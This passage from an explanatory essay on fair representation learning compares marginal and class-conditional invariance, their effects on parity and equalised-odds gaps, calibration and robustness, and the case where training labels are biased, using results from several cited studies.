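| 1 | 0.113 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 20.0% | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 20.1% |

Most of the fairness gain came with little added error. Raising the weight to 5 cut the parity gap by more than four fifths and increased overall error by less than a percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by less than half a point and added 3.5 points of error. At a weight of 50, the classifier misclassified more women than it would have by predicting a low income for all of them.

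Closing the first part of the gap added little error because existing mistakes count toward the minimum set by the base rates. Without an adversary, the error rates added up to 0.275, and a parity gap of zero requires a total of at least 0.197. The classifier could therefore close much of the gap by making different mistakes rather than more of them.

Still, both groups had higher error rates at every weight than with no adversary. Critics use the term "levelling down" when a gap closes because results get worse for the better-off group, or for everyone, and no one gains. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) point to earlier evaluations on real data in which cleaning lowered performance for all groups. They consider this unacceptable in fields such as medical diagnosis.

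Another possible benefit is accuracy parity, which means equal error rates across groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* notes that accuracy parity, unlike demographic parity, never rules out a perfect classifier. *Inherent Tradeoffs* proves that cleaning limits the difference in error rates if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is similar in both groups. But that limit is always at least the difference in base rates, so the guarantee is weak when demographic parity greatly reduces accuracy. On Adult, the difference in error rates was 11.5 points without an adversary and 11.2 at the highest adversary weight.

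### Equal approval rates, unequal errors

Parikh and colleagues compared marginal and class-conditional invariance in 1,800 training runs on five tabular datasets and 60 runs on chest X-rays. On the tabular data, they used fair normalising flows, which can bring the groups' distributions of Z very close together. They also varied the base rates, and the results below come from data in which they removed half of the positive examples from one group, usually the one with the lower base rate. In the Dutch census data, for example, the label is whether a person has a high-level occupation, and after the removal it was positive for 20% of women and 62% of men.

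Each cell shows the result without cleaning and then with the strongest marginal cleaning.

| Dataset | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| Adult | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| US communities (crime rate) | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
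| COMPAS | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

Marginal cleaning nearly closed the parity gap on every dataset. On the Dutch data, it also created a large difference in error rates between groups, where there had been almost none. This equalised-odds gap also widened on three other tabular datasets, but narrowed on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks.

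The widening depends partly on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off with the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. With a cut-off of 0.5, the equalised-odds gap widened only on the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22. On Adult it shrank from 0.39 to 0.06, but mainly because the classifier made very few positive predictions from the cleaned features, which left little room for gaps between groups.

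Class-conditional invariance looks much better in the paper's averages. On the Dutch data, it kept an AUC of 0.89 with an equalised-odds gap of 0.03, and it left the parity gap at 0.27, as the difference in base rates would suggest. But these averages don't match the paper's list of individual runs. For Adult, the average equalised-odds gap is 0.08, but the three listed runs have gaps of 0.41 to 0.48. For the Dutch data, the listed gaps are 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than with no cleaning. The two sets of figures can't describe the same models, so the tabular evidence for class-conditional cleaning is weak. In the X-ray results, which don't have this problem, class-conditional cleaning reduced the equalised-odds gap to 0.02 or less and lowered AUC by about a point.

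More than half of the AUC lost on the Dutch data was avoidable. When Parikh and colleagues equalised the distribution of the classifier's score instead of cleaning the features, the parity gap was again about 0.01, but AUC fell only to 0.81 rather than 0.71. The equalised-odds gap still rose to 0.26, so most of the new difference in error rates came from enforcing demographic parity itself. This is a good reason for a buyer with one fixed classifier to equalise the score rather than the whole record.

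### Why moderate cleaning can help

The exceptions in the table would make sense if cleaning reaches equalised odds before it reaches demographic parity. In the opening loan example, the bank approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A, but only 60% and 10% in group B. Raising group B's approvals from 30 to 44 can equalise the true-positive and false-positive rates. Demographic parity requires 56 approvals, the same as in group A, so the bank might approve 36 of group B's 40 repayers and 20 of its 60 defaulters. The true-positive rates then differ by 10 points and the false-positive rates by 13, this time in group B's favour.

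The larger of the two differences falls from 20 points to zero, then rises to 13. Someone who compared only the start and end would conclude that demographic parity improves equalised odds, but stopping earlier would have been better.

The X-ray results follow this pattern. For fluid in the lungs, Parikh and colleagues tried three strengths of marginal cleaning:

| Strength | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | AUC |
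|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.839 |
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.835 |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.835 |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.830 |

The middle setting did almost as well on equalised odds as the strongest class-conditional cleaning, which reached 0.016. The results for enlarged hearts follow the same pattern.

This may explain why many earlier studies reported that adversarial cleaning made error rates fairer. When Parikh and colleagues tried the usual adversarial methods on the X-rays, the classifiers had relatively small gaps, but probes could still recover sex with an AUC of about 0.95. They suggest that the earlier benefits came from weakening S's influence without removing it.

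The X-ray results also show that cleaning can have little effect on task performance. Without cleaning, probes recovered sex from the network's features with an AUC of 0.98. The strongest cleaning reduced this to between 0.60 and 0.64 and lowered the AUC for diagnosis by about one point, so most of the information about sex in the features was of little use for diagnosis. McNamara and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that fairness reduced performance only slightly when factors unrelated to S could predict the label.

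### The same score with a different meaning

A calibrated score matches outcomes, so about 80% of people with a score of 80% should repay. If two groups have different base rates, marginal invariance prevents the score from being calibrated in both.

In the lender's example, the group-aware sanitiser assigns Z = 1 to half of each group. Across both groups, 80% of people with Z = 1 repay, compared with 20% of people with Z = 0. If the classifier uses these repayment rates as scores, each group's mean score is 50%. But 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay, so the scores are on average 20 points too low for group A and 20 points too high for group B.

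The same reasoning holds for any invariant Z. If both groups have the same average score, the difference between their average errors must equal the difference in their base rates. On the Dutch data, where base rates differed by 42 points, marginal cleaning produced scores that were 22 points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. The classifier was already poorly calibrated without cleaning, but the difference between the groups was half as large.

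The change matters more on the X-rays, because the original scores were good. For fluid in the lungs, cleaning raised the gap between the errors for women and men from 1 point to 10. The cleaned scores overstated women's risk by 7 points and understated men's by 3. A doctor who reads the score as a probability would treat women as sicker than they are.

Class-conditional invariance causes a milder version of the same problem, with a difference of 7 points on that task. It can also hide differences among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose doctors tend to diagnose women later, so women with the disease are more severely ill on average. To give both groups the same distribution of Z, the sanitiser has to assign some severely ill women the same code as moderately ill men. The classifier may still detect the disease equally well in both groups, but anyone who uses Z to decide who needs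 treatment first would rank those women too low.

### When the population changes

A sanitiser's guarantee may not hold outside the population it was trained on. Suppose repayment in group A falls from 70% to 50% after the lender has trained its group-aware sanitiser. The sanitiser still changes two sevenths of group A's ones to zeros, so the lender approves 36% of group A and 50% of group B. The parity gap has grown from zero to 14 points, even though the groups' base rates have moved closer together.

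Class-conditional invariance is more robust to changes in base rates. If the mix of features among people with a given outcome in a given group stays the same, so does their mix of codes, however common the outcome becomes. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on populations with increasingly unequal ones. The marginal method's parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional method's equalised-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, although its parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

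*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Z guarantees demographic parity in every population unless it is the same for everyone. If Z has at least two values, a rule based on it can approve some people and reject others. There must then be an approved person in one group and a rejected person in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, the rule approves everyone in one group and no one in the other.

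The proof is correct, but it describes an extreme case and assumes a sanitiser that adds no noise. If the sanitiser randomly flips its output with probability 0.25, between 25% and 75% of any group has Z = 1, so the gap can't exceed 50 points in any population. Noise can therefore limit the gap, but it can't guarantee a gap of zero.

The guarantee would fail if a bank branch attracted different kinds of people within each group than the training set contains, for instance younger men but not younger women. Different group sizes alone wouldn't break it, because the parity gap compares rates within groups. The example Lechner and colleagues give of the danger therefore doesn't work, since it compares a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a branch that has 80 and 37 applicants.

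They also show that keeping the population fixed isn't enough for equalised odds. Suppose Z allows perfect predictions of two different labels, such as repaying a loan and making an insurance claim. The perfect classifier for one label could then be used to predict the other. For Z to guarantee equalised odds on both tasks, each label, used as a prediction of the other, would need equal error rates across groups. This is possible only if both labels have equal base rates across groups, or in trivial cases such as two labels that are exact opposites. The theorem fits TransFair's finding that cleaned features did much worse on labels unlike the one used in training.

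### Test data that resemble the training data

Most studies split one dataset at random into training and test data, so any bias in one is also in the other. Jones and colleagues argue that cleaning cannot improve performance in this setting. They divide the features of a medical image into those caused by the disease and those caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin.

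If skin colour adds nothing to the diagnosis once the lesion is known, a well-trained ordinary model doesn't use it, and cleaning has nothing to remove. If skin colour does help, cleaning removes useful information, and performance drops on test data with the same pattern. Jones and colleagues conclude that, when training and test data come from the same distribution, removing sensitive information that an ordinary model would have used lowers performance.

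Their proof relies on a slightly too strong assumption, that clean features can't depend on the group features at all. The earlier group-blind map that multiplies two features by the sign of the second is a counterexample. It hides the group and keeps the label predictable, but it needs the group feature to cancel its effect. A weaker conclusion still holds, namely that no classifier using cleaned features can beat the best possible classifier using the originals on test data like the training data. With little training data, cleaning might still help by reducing overfitting, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

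They tested the argument in 660 training runs on five collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, with 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. For each combination, they trained an ordinary model and two adversarial ones on the original data and on three deliberately biased versions. Each version altered half of the positive cases in one group:

- Different presentation: they blurred the images.
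- Different base rates: they deleted the cases.
- Different labelling: they marked the cases as negative.

With the original data for both training and testing, adversarial cleaning left accuracy about the same or lower in both groups for all 11 combinations. This agrees with the theory.

Jones and colleagues then trained on the biased versions and tested on the original data, where removing a misleading shortcut should help. Cleaning clearly raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the blurring made the groups' images look different and the sensitive attribute was easy to predict from the images. It brought little benefit when the bias came from deleted cases or wrong labels. Where the attribute was hard to predict, cleaning substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. They suggest that the features that reveal the group are then entangled with those that reveal the disease,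 so a sanitiser can't remove one without damaging the other.

These experiments treat the original datasets as unbiased, which is probably not quite true. Blurring half of one group's positive images is also a much simpler bias than a hospital would encounter. But the results are a reason to check how the groups differ before choosing a sanitiser.

### If the labels themselves are unjust

So far we have counted a prediction as wrong if it differs from the recorded label. Defenders of cleaning can reply that some labels reflect prejudice, and that a classifier's predictions should differ from those labels.

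Suppose 60% of the employees in each group do good work and deserve promotion. Managers recognise all of the good workers in group A but only two thirds of those in group B, so the recorded base rates are 60% and 40%. A classifier that promotes all the good workers and no one else has an error rate of zero in group A and 20% in group B when measured against the managers' labels, which is the minimum that the base-rate limit requires. But every counted error is a good worker in group B whom the managers failed to recognise, so the classifier loses measured accuracy only by correcting their unfair labels.

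This reply also weakens the case for equalised odds. Because the recorded labels are the managers' decisions, a classifier that reproduces them perfectly has an equalised-odds gap of zero. Class-conditional invariance relies on the same labels, so it would also preserve the managers' bias.

But demographic parity fixes only the number of promotions, so group B's additional promotions may not go to the good workers whom the managers overlooked. The labels don't distinguish those workers from the rest of group B, so a sanitiser trained on the labels has to find them by their resemblance to recognised good workers.

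Experiments with deliberately wrong labels, such as the labelling test by Jones and colleagues, suggest that ordinary cleaning works badly when labels are wrong. In *Fair Representation Learning with Unreliable Labels*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) flipped labels in Adult, COMPAS and a synthetic dataset. In tests with a single two-valued attribute, the accuracy of existing autoencoder methods dropped sharply and their parity gaps grew once more than 20% of the labels were flipped. They conclude that a classifier trained to predict biased labels gives biased results however fair its features are. That is too strong, because a classifier can't have a parity gap if its features are independent of S. The growing gaps show that the codes still contained information about S.

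Zhang and colleagues proposed a sanitiser that tries to infer the unbiased labels. It divides each person's code into a part for the task and a part that holds the sensitive information. It then models the recorded label as the result of an unknown ideal label, which it infers from the task part, and prejudice, which depends on the sensitive part. If the sensitive part predicts someone's recorded label well, the method rates that label as more likely to be biased. In their tests, it was generally more accurate than the other methods as the share of flipped labels grew.

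The method has to assume that a link between the recorded label and S comes from prejudice. The recorded data can't confirm this, because base rates of 60% and 40% would look the same whether managers overlooked good workers in group B or the groups performed differently. Someone has to check the labels against other evidence, for example by asking new reviewers to judge a sample of the work without knowing who did it.

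Defenders of demographic parity can make a different argument when the labels are accurate but the difference they record has unjust causes. If past discrimination left one group with less wealth, its members may really default more often. Demographic parity is then a choice to share loans more equally. It reduces accuracy, and some additional borrowers default, which harms them as well as the bank. The argument is even weaker in medicine, because a patient with a missed diagnosis goes untreated whatever caused the difference in disease rates.
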